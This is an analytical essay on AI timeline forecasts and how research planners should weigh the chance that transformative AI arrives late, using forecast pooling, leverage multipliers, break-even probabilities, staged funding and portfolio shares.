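| | Median (years) | S(10) | S(30) | S(50) | Share of the pool's S(30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 3% |
| Cotra | 13 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 24% |
| Erdil | 40 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 73% |
| Linear pool | 13 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 100% |

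The pool has almost the same median as Cotra's forecast, but a planner who used Cotra's curve as a compromise would value a 30-year program at 20 units instead of 28, and a 50-year program at about half its value under the pool.

Of the other rules, averaging years gives an S(30) of 0.32, averaging log-years gives 0.20, and taking the geometric mean of odds gives 0.17. People also use such rules informally. In a later comment on *AI Timelines*, a reader placed himself about halfway between Cotra and Kokotajlo "in geometric mean", which implies a median of about 7 years. With a σ of 1, that leaves 8% of the probability after year 30, compared with 11% for a linear pool of the same two forecasts.

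The linear pool's S(30) depends more on who is on the panel than on the assumed σ. Without Erdil, it falls from 0.28 to 0.11, and without Kokotajlo it rises to 0.41. Any σ from 0.7 to 1.3 gives an S(30) between 0.26 and 0.30, because raising σ adds to the tails of the two forecasters with shorter timelines and takes a little from Erdil's. Over the same values of σ, the geometric mean of odds gives an S(30) between 0.07 and 0.24. A planner who knows only the members' medians can therefore estimate the linear pool's S(30) fairly well in this case, although each member's own tail is much less certain.

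Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast has moved later since 2023 and Erdil's has moved earlier. Erdil's change affects the tail more. If his median fell from 40 years to 20, which is roughly what his current date of 2045 implies, and the other two forecasts stayed the same, S(30) would drop by nine percentage points. Doubling Kokotajlo's median from 4 years to 8 would add back only about two points.

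### What the Metaculus forecast contains

Metaculus publishes the most quoted pooled timeline. Its main question is when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The criteria include a robotics test, as Sarma and colleagues point out, so AI that is dangerous in other ways could arrive well before the question resolves.

The figures below come from copies of the question page from December 2024 and February 2025, and from an October 2026 Metaculus question list, which doesn't include the final column.

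| Date of forecast | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | After 2199 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | July 2027 | January 2032 | April 2043 | 2.7% |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 | 1.7% |
| October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 | – |

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the median moved seven months later while the 75% date moved a year and a half earlier. The chance that a program due in 2037 would finish in time fell, although someone who followed only the median would have concluded that slow programs had become slightly more valuable.

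On the latest figures, a program due to finish in October 2036 has a 25% chance of being in time. A 30-year program would finish in 2056, and from the quartiles alone we can tell only that its chance is between 0 and 25%. If we fit a curve through the median and the 75% date, the estimated chance is 4% with a Weibull distribution, 7% with a lognormal and 8% with a log-logistic.

The question's date scale ends on 25 December 2199, and forecasters put any probability of a later date or "never" beyond it. The share after 2199 suggests that the community forecast has a fatter tail than a lognormal. A lognormal through the community's February 2025 median and 75% date would put about 0.6% after 2199, compared with the community's 1.7%. For December 2024, the figures are 1.2% and 2.7%. A minority of forecasters could expect a very long wait, or many could each leave a few percent for "never".

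A small part of the late probability comes from the scoring system. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every forecast's density to prevent extreme scores. If the scale has a length of one, that layer holds about 1% of the probability, so it can contribute at most about one percentage point to S in 2056. That could be a noticeable share of a figure between 4% and 8%.

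The pooling rule matters more. Metaculus describes its community prediction as the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. If the site takes that median separately for each date, a minority with long timelines has little influence on the tail, however sure its members are. If it instead averages the curves on date questions, the same minority could account for most of the tail. *Metaculus and medians*, a forum comment about epidemic forecasts, complains that medians hide both the upper tails and the forecasters with outlying views. It accepts medians as a way to find the most accurate figure but asks for expected values as well, which a planner valuing a slow program also needs.

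In an account of its record on AI questions, Metaculus described a second aggregate, which gives more weight to users with better records and then "extremises" the result, pushing probabilities away from 50%. Extremising can improve accuracy when members hold different pieces of evidence, because the group as a whole should then be surer than its typical member. It also shrinks the tail of the forecast. For example, multiplying the log odds of an 8% chance of late arrival by 1.5 would reduce that chance to 2.5%.

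### Deferring to the pool or using one's own model

Planners with their own timeline model still have to decide how much weight to give other people's forecasts. The best evidence for deferring is crowds' record on resolved questions. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* found that, on yes-or-no Metaculus questions, the whole community's prediction was usually better than that of a few accomplished forecasters. Crowds do best when their members think independently, and *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality* found little evidence that Metaculus users copy one another.

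This record comes mostly from yes-or-no questions, and all of the questions resolved within a few years. A crowd that is good at forecasting next year's benchmark scores could still be poor at estimating the probability that TAI arrives after 2050. Individual modellers have no record on that question either, so this objection weakens the case for the crowd but gives no reason to prefer any one model.

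Ord's argument from disagreement among well-informed people doesn't depend on track records. He adds that these people come from different fields, and that no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence. If this argument leads the forecaster with a 5-year median to give a 10% chance that the forecaster with the 40-year median has the right model, S(30) rises from 0.005 to 0.07, and the estimated value of a slow program becomes 13 times as high. A similar concession by the forecaster with the 40-year median lowers S(30) only from 0.66 to 0.59.

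Someone with a detailed model might reply that the other forecasters aren't peers. The weather simulations partly support this, since combining a good source with a much worse one did harm when there was little past data. But the researchers who designed the simulations knew which source was better, while an AI forecaster has to judge this without outcomes to check against. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In such cases the modeller can't attribute the disagreement to others not having seen the evidence.

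A stronger reason for forecasters to keep their own models separate is that pooling depends on it. If each forecaster averages in the others' opinions before stating a number, a planner who pools those numbers counts the same opinions more than once, and the group seems to agree more than it does. Forecasters can avoid this by stating one forecast from their own model, which is better for pooling, and another that allows for disagreement, which is better to act on.

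Planners also need to update each forecaster's weight as years pass. Suppose that TAI hasn't arrived after eight years. Each forecaster revises their own curve, and the chance of no TAI by year 30 is now 0.02 for the short forecaster and 0.67 for the long one. A planner who averages these equally gets 0.34, about the same as at the start. But the short forecaster had given only a 25% chance of eight years without TAI, while the long forecaster had given 99%. Accounting for this shifts the long forecaster's weight from 50% to 80%, which raises the pooled chance to 0.54. Surveys that poll a fresh panel each time and weight everyone equally leave out this reweighting.

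The planner may not need an exact weight to make a single decision. Suppose a 30-year program is worth funding only if its chance of finishing in time is at least 10%. A planner whose own model gives 0.005, and who accepts the linear pool's figure of 0.33, should fund the program if the pool's weight should be at least about 29%. A planner whose own model gives 0.66 should fund it regardless of the pool's weight.

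## How much weight planners give to late arrival

Planners have to decide what to fund before anyone can know how likely transformative AI (TAI) is to arrive late. Their decisions also depend on how much good a unit of work would do if TAI came early or late (its leverage).

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns of two mistakes that governments could make with an uncertain forecast. They may treat the most convenient of many credible dates as certain, or they may put off acting until the uncertainty clears, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to happen before transformative AI arrives. He recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and begun to bet on early arrival.

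Ord's case for slower work rests partly on compounding growth. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Research fields can grow similarly, but only over many years. Ord also thinks the discount for finishing too late is often smaller than people assume. His five-year book keeps 80% of its value on his own forecast. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

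Ord's forecast roughly supports this guess. A lognormal curve fitted to its early half gives S(10) of about 0.57 and S(3) of about 0.9, so a ten-year option beats a three-year one if it is worth at least 1.6 times as much. A program that needs 40 years would have to be worth about four times as much as the three-year project, because a lognormal fitted to the late half of the forecast gives S(40) of about 0.23. That is within Ord's "several times", although he was writing about books and careers.

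Ord adds that the world may look very different if TAI takes until 2035, with other companies in the lead and possibly other core technologies. He would therefore give less weight to work tailored to today's conditions. This favors a general theory of agency over a technique that works only on current models. In July 2026 he still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him.

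### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agrees that forecasts should be broad but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He gives full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks work has more leverage if AI comes early. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) condenses his reasons to two: fewer people will have had time to take up the problem, so each person's work counts for more, and researchers can target their work more precisely because they probably know which companies, techniques and political leaders will matter.

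Greenblatt's 25% and 50% dates are half as far away as those in an earlier example, where a forecaster gave 25% within 5 years and 50% within 10, so the same three curves fit his forecast with every date halved. On these curves, the chance that his milestone has not arrived is between 0.018 and 0.10 after 20 years, S(20), and between 0.0001 and 0.04 after 40 years, S(40). His milestone should come before TAI, so the chance of no TAI by each date is somewhat higher. Even so, a 40-year program looks poor on his forecast before any adjustment for leverage.

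He also argues that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Forethought's note on leverage partly agrees, saying that direct work for short timelines builds a research community that could later turn to other problems, but that postponing long-timeline work sometimes has drawbacks. Greenblatt's claim is more convincing for skills and institutions than for results. A team that spends three years monitoring current models will have trained researchers who could later study agency, but it won't have done three years of theory or brought any child three years closer to adulthood.

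### How leverage rescales the tail

A planner can combine probability and leverage by multiplying them for each scenario and rescaling the results to add up to one:

share of scenario i = pᵢLᵢ ÷ (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃),

where p is a scenario's probability and L its leverage. Suppose early, middle and late arrival have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and leverage multipliers of 3, 1 and 1/3. The products are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.133. Dividing each by their sum, 1.333, gives shares of 67.5%, 22.5% and 10%. Late arrival began as the most likely scenario and ends with a tenth of the weight.

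These multipliers come from tlevin, who used 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and 1/3 for later years. tlevin roughly adapted them from the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal 2024 survey by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. tlevin says they are "quite possibly" totally wrong, but that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as those for lower ones.

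tlevin applied them to the dates of the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come before TAI and some after. Greenblatt had endorsed a rough spread for these decisions, with 15% of their importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The multipliers turn this into 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%.

The post's example is a two-year master's degree that would take up 2027 and 2028 and make its holder 40% more effective until 2036. Without the multipliers, the degree is worth about 5% more than starting work immediately, but with them it is worth 30% less. Starting immediately becomes the better option once the multiplier for the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2 (original arithmetic), so a far weaker preference for early work than tlevin's would be enough to reject the degree.

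The 10% share overstates the weight relevant to slow research because it covers every late date, including many that come before a slow program would finish. If the 0.4 probability of late arrival includes 0.10 for dates more than 40 years away, only a quarter of the 10% share, or 2.5%, is relevant to a program that takes 40 years.

But a multiplier of 1/3 may be too low for this kind of research. Later workers would make a slow program less important only if they could do the same job in the time left, and they can't if the job takes decades. tlevin objects that researchers planning for long timelines also have to guess at a future unlike the present. That is a serious problem for research on particular systems, but a smaller one for a plan to raise more capable researchers, who could study whatever systems existed when they grew up. The remaining reason for a discount is that other people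 may solve alignment another way over 40 years.

### Why medium timelines may have the most leverage

Early scenarios have less of an advantage in Forethought's January 2026 note. It considers full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to go well:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without takeover.

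Two of its contributors, Mia and Will, separately estimated the last term by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier problems having been avoided. Each cell lists Mia's estimate first.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
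| No failure to reflect well or to reconcile different values | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future (published product) | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Both contributors put the highest value on preventing a takeover in 2035. By then, slower AI progress and better preparation would make it harder for a small group to seize power than in 2027. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead, and both think a handful of people would be more likely to take control if it did. Mia's estimates imply that preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027, and 93% more than in 2045. The other contributor's estimates imply 54% and 58%. Mia's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, which reduces her 93% to about 75%.

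The best scenario to aim for also depends on what the planner has to offer. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start now probably have the most leverage on shorter timelines, where they can reduce takeover risk more. Funders probably have more leverage if AI arrives around 2035. New organizations need time before they can spend large sums well, and slower progress might leave a period when funders could pay for large amounts of human-level AI labor under human control. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover may do the most good if AI arrives later still, because takeover is then less likely to wipe out its benefits.

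Forethought calls the note rough. Mia and Will had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, and they say they could have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. They mainly argue that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk. The estimates stop at 2045, about 20 years before a 40-year program started now would finish.

### Worlds where extra work matters most

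In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Ladish (2023) put a 70% chance on AGI within 20 years but proposed planning around a median of about 30 years. He gave late arrival this extra weight because he expected that most worlds that solve alignment would first delay AGI. This planning rule favors slow research more than his forecast does, because slow research fits the longer timelines of those worlds.

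Jackson Wagner objected in a reply to Ladish that planners should concentrate on worlds that barely succeed or barely fail. Extra work makes little difference in a world that is almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed. In a simple model of this, a unit of work raises the odds of success by the same proportion in every scenario. If p is the current chance of success, the work's effect on that chance is proportional to p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50%.

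Someone who thinks the chance of success is 10% if AI arrives early, 30% if it arrives in the middle period and 50% if it arrives late should therefore favor late scenarios. Someone who puts those chances at 50%, 70% and 90% should favor early ones. The table applies these and the other multipliers to probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 for early, middle and late arrival.

| Source of the multipliers | Share of late arrival |
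|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| tlevin | 10% |
| Mia's values of the future | 28% |
| Will's values of the future | 34% |
| tlevin's multipliers times Mia's or Will's values | 6% or 9% |
| Success chances of 10%, 30% and 50% | 53% |
| Success chances of 50%, 70% and 90% | 21% |

The rows that use Mia's or Will's values alone rest on the assumption that work reduces takeover risk equally in every scenario. Across the table, the late share ranges from 6% to 53%, although the forecast stays the same. Leverage deserves at least as much scrutiny as the tail, but Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that it has received far less attention than the probability of each timeline.

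### Whether slow work can wait

Some planners would spend now on early scenarios and leave the rest for later. If TAI comes soon, only work done now can help, and if it comes late, there will be time to do the other work afterwards. Cotton-Barratt made part of this argument in 2015. He thought early AI relatively unlikely, but suggested that society might be giving it too little attention, given that there would be no later chance to prepare for it. But he also argued that, other things being equal, people should do work earlier. These two pieces of advice conflict for a 40-year program, because starting one now means working early on a scenario in which TAI comes late.

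Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gives reasons both to wait and to start early. One reason to wait is that planners see distant problems less clearly. The reasons to start early are that some work sets the direction for later efforts, improves people's skills or helps a field grow, and that some tasks require many steps in sequence.

The argument against deferring research depends mostly on the last of these reasons. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) considers the claim that safety researchers should wait because they will know more about AGI shortly before it arrives. He agrees that some work has to wait, but argues that conceptual research probably takes years however many people work on it, and that spreading a counterintuitive idea through a field can take years more. Hiring quickly also brings in people with less relevant knowledge,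 who need training. Soares made a similar point about serial labor.

How much a delay costs depends on how many of the program's steps have to happen in sequence. Suppose a program needs 40 years at its current size, of which s years are sequential. After ten years it gets ten times as many staff, who complete the remaining work ten times as fast but can't shorten the sequential part. If nobody starts until then, the program finishes in year

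10 + s + (40 − s) ÷ 10.

Alternatively, a small team could begin the sequential steps now and leave the rest for the larger staff. The table compares the two plans, assuming that the program can be divided this way. The chances of finishing in time are based on a lognormal forecast with a 25% chance that AI arrives by year 5 and a 50% chance by year 10. If the whole program started now and never added staff, it would finish in year 40, with a 9% chance of being in time.

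| Sequential years | Everything starts in year 10 | Sequential steps start now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 23 (21%) | Year 13 (40%) |
| 20 | Year 32 (13%) | Year 22 (22%) |
| 30 | Year 41 (8%) | Year 31 (14%) |
| 40 | Year 50 (6%) | Year 40 (9%) |

Deferral looks reasonable in the first two rows if the only alternative is to run the whole program at its current size. It looks much worse compared with starting the sequential steps now, which brings the finish forward by ten years in every row. Planners therefore have a good reason to delay only the parts of a program that extra staff could speed up.

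The case for an early start is less clear for theoretical work, because AI systems that could reason reliably and much faster than people might get through decades of conceptual steps in a few years. But by the time such systems existed, TAI would probably be close, and the researchers would face the time pressure Byrnes describes. The case is clearest for the biological programs, because AI labor would not make children grow up faster.

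### Reporting a break-even probability

Planners who can't estimate the tail can instead report how much probability it would need to contain. Suppose a slow program needs R years and is worth k times as much as a quick project if both finish in time. If they cost the same, they are equally valuable when

S(R) = (quick project's chance of finishing in time) ÷ k.

Suppose a 40-year program would be worth 15 times as much as a three-year project if each finished before TAI arrived, and the three-year project has an 87% chance of finishing in time. A planner should choose the 40-year program if S(40), the probability that TAI takes longer than 40 years, is above 0.87 ÷ 15, or about 5.8%.

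If a forecaster gives AI a 25% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, the chance that it has not arrived within 40 years, S(40), ranges from 0.018 to 0.10 depending on the curve used. The break-even point lies inside this range, so the planner would choose the quick project on the Weibull curve and the slow program on the lognormal or log-logistic. An estimate from only one curve would not show that the decision depends on the choice of curve.

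| Slow program's payoff, relative to the quick project's | Break-even S(40) | Curves that favor the slow program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.174 | None |
| 15 times | 0.058 | Lognormal and log-logistic |
| 30 times | 0.029 | Lognormal and log-logistic |
| 100 times | 0.009 | All three |

The choice of curve affects which project is worth more only if the payoff ratio is between about 9 and 49. Below 9, the quick project is worth more on all three curves, and above 49, the slow program is. If there is a 20% chance that the AI never arrives, the slow program is worth more on all three curves at any ratio above about 4.4.

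People with different forecasts can use nearly the same break-even point. Under most published forecasts, the three-year project's chance of finishing in time is roughly 0.7 to 1, so with a payoff ratio of 15 the break-even point is between 0.047 and 0.067. The next table compares the break-even point with the forecasts.

| Forecast | Milestone | S(40) | Better choice at a ratio of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
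| Greenblatt (three fitted curves) | AI research and development fully automated | 0.0001 to 0.04 | Quick project |
| Kokotajlo | AI matching top experts | 0 to just over 0.10 | Undetermined |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | 0.10 to 0.50 | Slow program |
| Ord | TAI | 0.10 to 0.50 | Slow program |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 0.40 | Slow program |

The expert panel's probability of late arrival is at least six times the break-even point, and Lifland's and Ord's are also above it. More precise estimates from these three wouldn't change the decision. Kokotajlo's published figures don't show whether his probability is above break-even, so his would be the most useful to ask about.

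The break-even point also depends heavily on Greenblatt's claim about transfer. The figure of 0.87 applies only if the three-year project is equally useful whenever TAI arrives after year 3, even in year 50. If its results were useless for systems built after year 10, the project would help only if TAI arrived between years 3 and 10, which has a probability of 0.37. The break-even S(40) would then fall from 0.058 to 0.025.

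Leverage can move the break-even point much further in the other direction. Multiplying the slow program's payoff by 1/3 cuts the ratio from 15 to 5 and raises the break-even S(40) to 0.174. Also tripling the quick project's payoff cuts the ratio to 1.7 and raises the break-even point to 0.52, which no forecast with a ten-year median can reach. The 0.52 figure is an upper limit, because the threefold multiplier should apply only when TAI comes early. If planners estimated the slow program's payoff in the original ratio of 15 by imagining a world where TAI arrives late, they have already allowed for other people's work in that world and shouldn't apply the 1/3 discount as well.

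Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that an unfinished agenda could still guide research by AI systems, which also challenges the break-even calculation. If an unfinished program gave AI systems 5.8% of the finished program's value, the slow program would break even at a payoff ratio of 15 even with no tail. In the comments, Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by about a factor of ten, which would leave 10%, more than the 5.8% needed. But he meant this as a criticism, because he thinks the same hours might do more good in safety work on current systems or in governance. Nikola Jurkovic replied that AI agents would pursue an agenda only if the leaders of AI companies, or the agents themselves, respected it. Wentworth disagreed, because he expects outside researchers to have access to nearly the best models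 and to direct them as they like.

### Staged funding

A planner close to the break-even point doesn't have to commit to all 40 years at once. If a program costs the same each year and stops when TAI arrives, its expected cost under the three curves is 12 to 14 years of spending, about a third of the cost of running all 40 years. The choice of curve has little effect on this cost but changes the program's chance of finishing in time more than fivefold.

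Reviews can lower the cost further if they show whether the research works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first ten years of work show the approach is sound, and the funder stops if they don't. If success at this stage is the main uncertainty, a program initially worth 15 times as much as the quick project is worth 50 times as much after a good result. On the lognormal curve, the review cuts expected spending from about 14 years' worth to under 10 without reducing the program's chance of success.

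After a good result and ten years without TAI, the funder would compare the 30 years still needed with a new three-year project. The break-even chance of finishing in time would be about 0.016. The program's chance would be 0.04 on the Weibull curve and about 0.18 to 0.20 on the other two, so all three would favor continuing. Without the good result, the ratio would still be 15 and the break-even chance about 0.05, so the Weibull curve would still favor stopping. Staging helps here mainly because funders learn about the program, since ten years without TAI don't show which tail is right.

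This works best when early results are informative. A theory of agency might produce definitions and theorems that other researchers could check within ten years. A program to raise more capable researchers could test its genetic methods early, but nobody would know whether the children would be good at alignment research until they grew up.

Interruptions also reduce the chance that the program finishes in time. If funding lapses for a year at each of four reviews, the program finishes in year 44 instead of year 40, and that chance falls by 13% on the log-logistic curve, 16% on the lognormal and 40% on the Weibull. Funders who want the benefits of staging can avoid these gaps by deciding on each stage before the previous one runs out of money.

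### Portfolios

Individual researchers usually have to pick one plan. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes an exercise in which they write down their credence in AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan they would follow if they were sure of each date, and how much that plan would reduce the risk. They then follow the plan with the largest risk reduction after weighting by credence. This is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a field had similar beliefs and used this method, they would all choose the same plan. The last date, 2042, is also too early for a program that needs 30 or 40 years.

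A large funder can spread its money across scenarios, and has reason to, because extra spending on any one of them eventually achieves less. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* recommends a balanced portfolio that covers different time frames, although it notes that planners can target near-term risks better. The right balance depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of spending on a scenario adds the same benefit, the best budget shares are proportional to each scenario's probability times its leverage multiplier. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and tlevin's multipliers, late scenarios would get 10% of the budget. If returns diminish more slowly, so that benefit grows with the square root of spending, the best shares are proportional to the squares of those weights, and late scenarios would get only 2%. Without the multipliers, late scenarios would get 40% in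 the first case and 47% in the second.

Nobody has a good measure of how the field currently divides its effort. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks that people trying to reduce existential risk put far too much weight on plans that only help if AGI arrives within ten years. Ord suspects something similar but says the full portfolio is hard to know, while tlevin isn't sure the field's division is far from the leverage-weighted shares. Cook finds that misplaced confidence in short timelines is worse than misplaced confidence in longer ones. This is a reason to hold some money in reserve, but doing so doesn't start any slow research programs.

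Funders also have to consider the minimum size of each program. A few mathematicians can work on a theory of agency for decades with a small share of a large funder's budget. Benson-Tilsen thinks that amplifying adult brains would take decades without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so giving it 2% or even 10% of an ordinary philanthropic budget might achieve very little. A funder may do better to pay for early experiments that would show whether a government should take on such a program.
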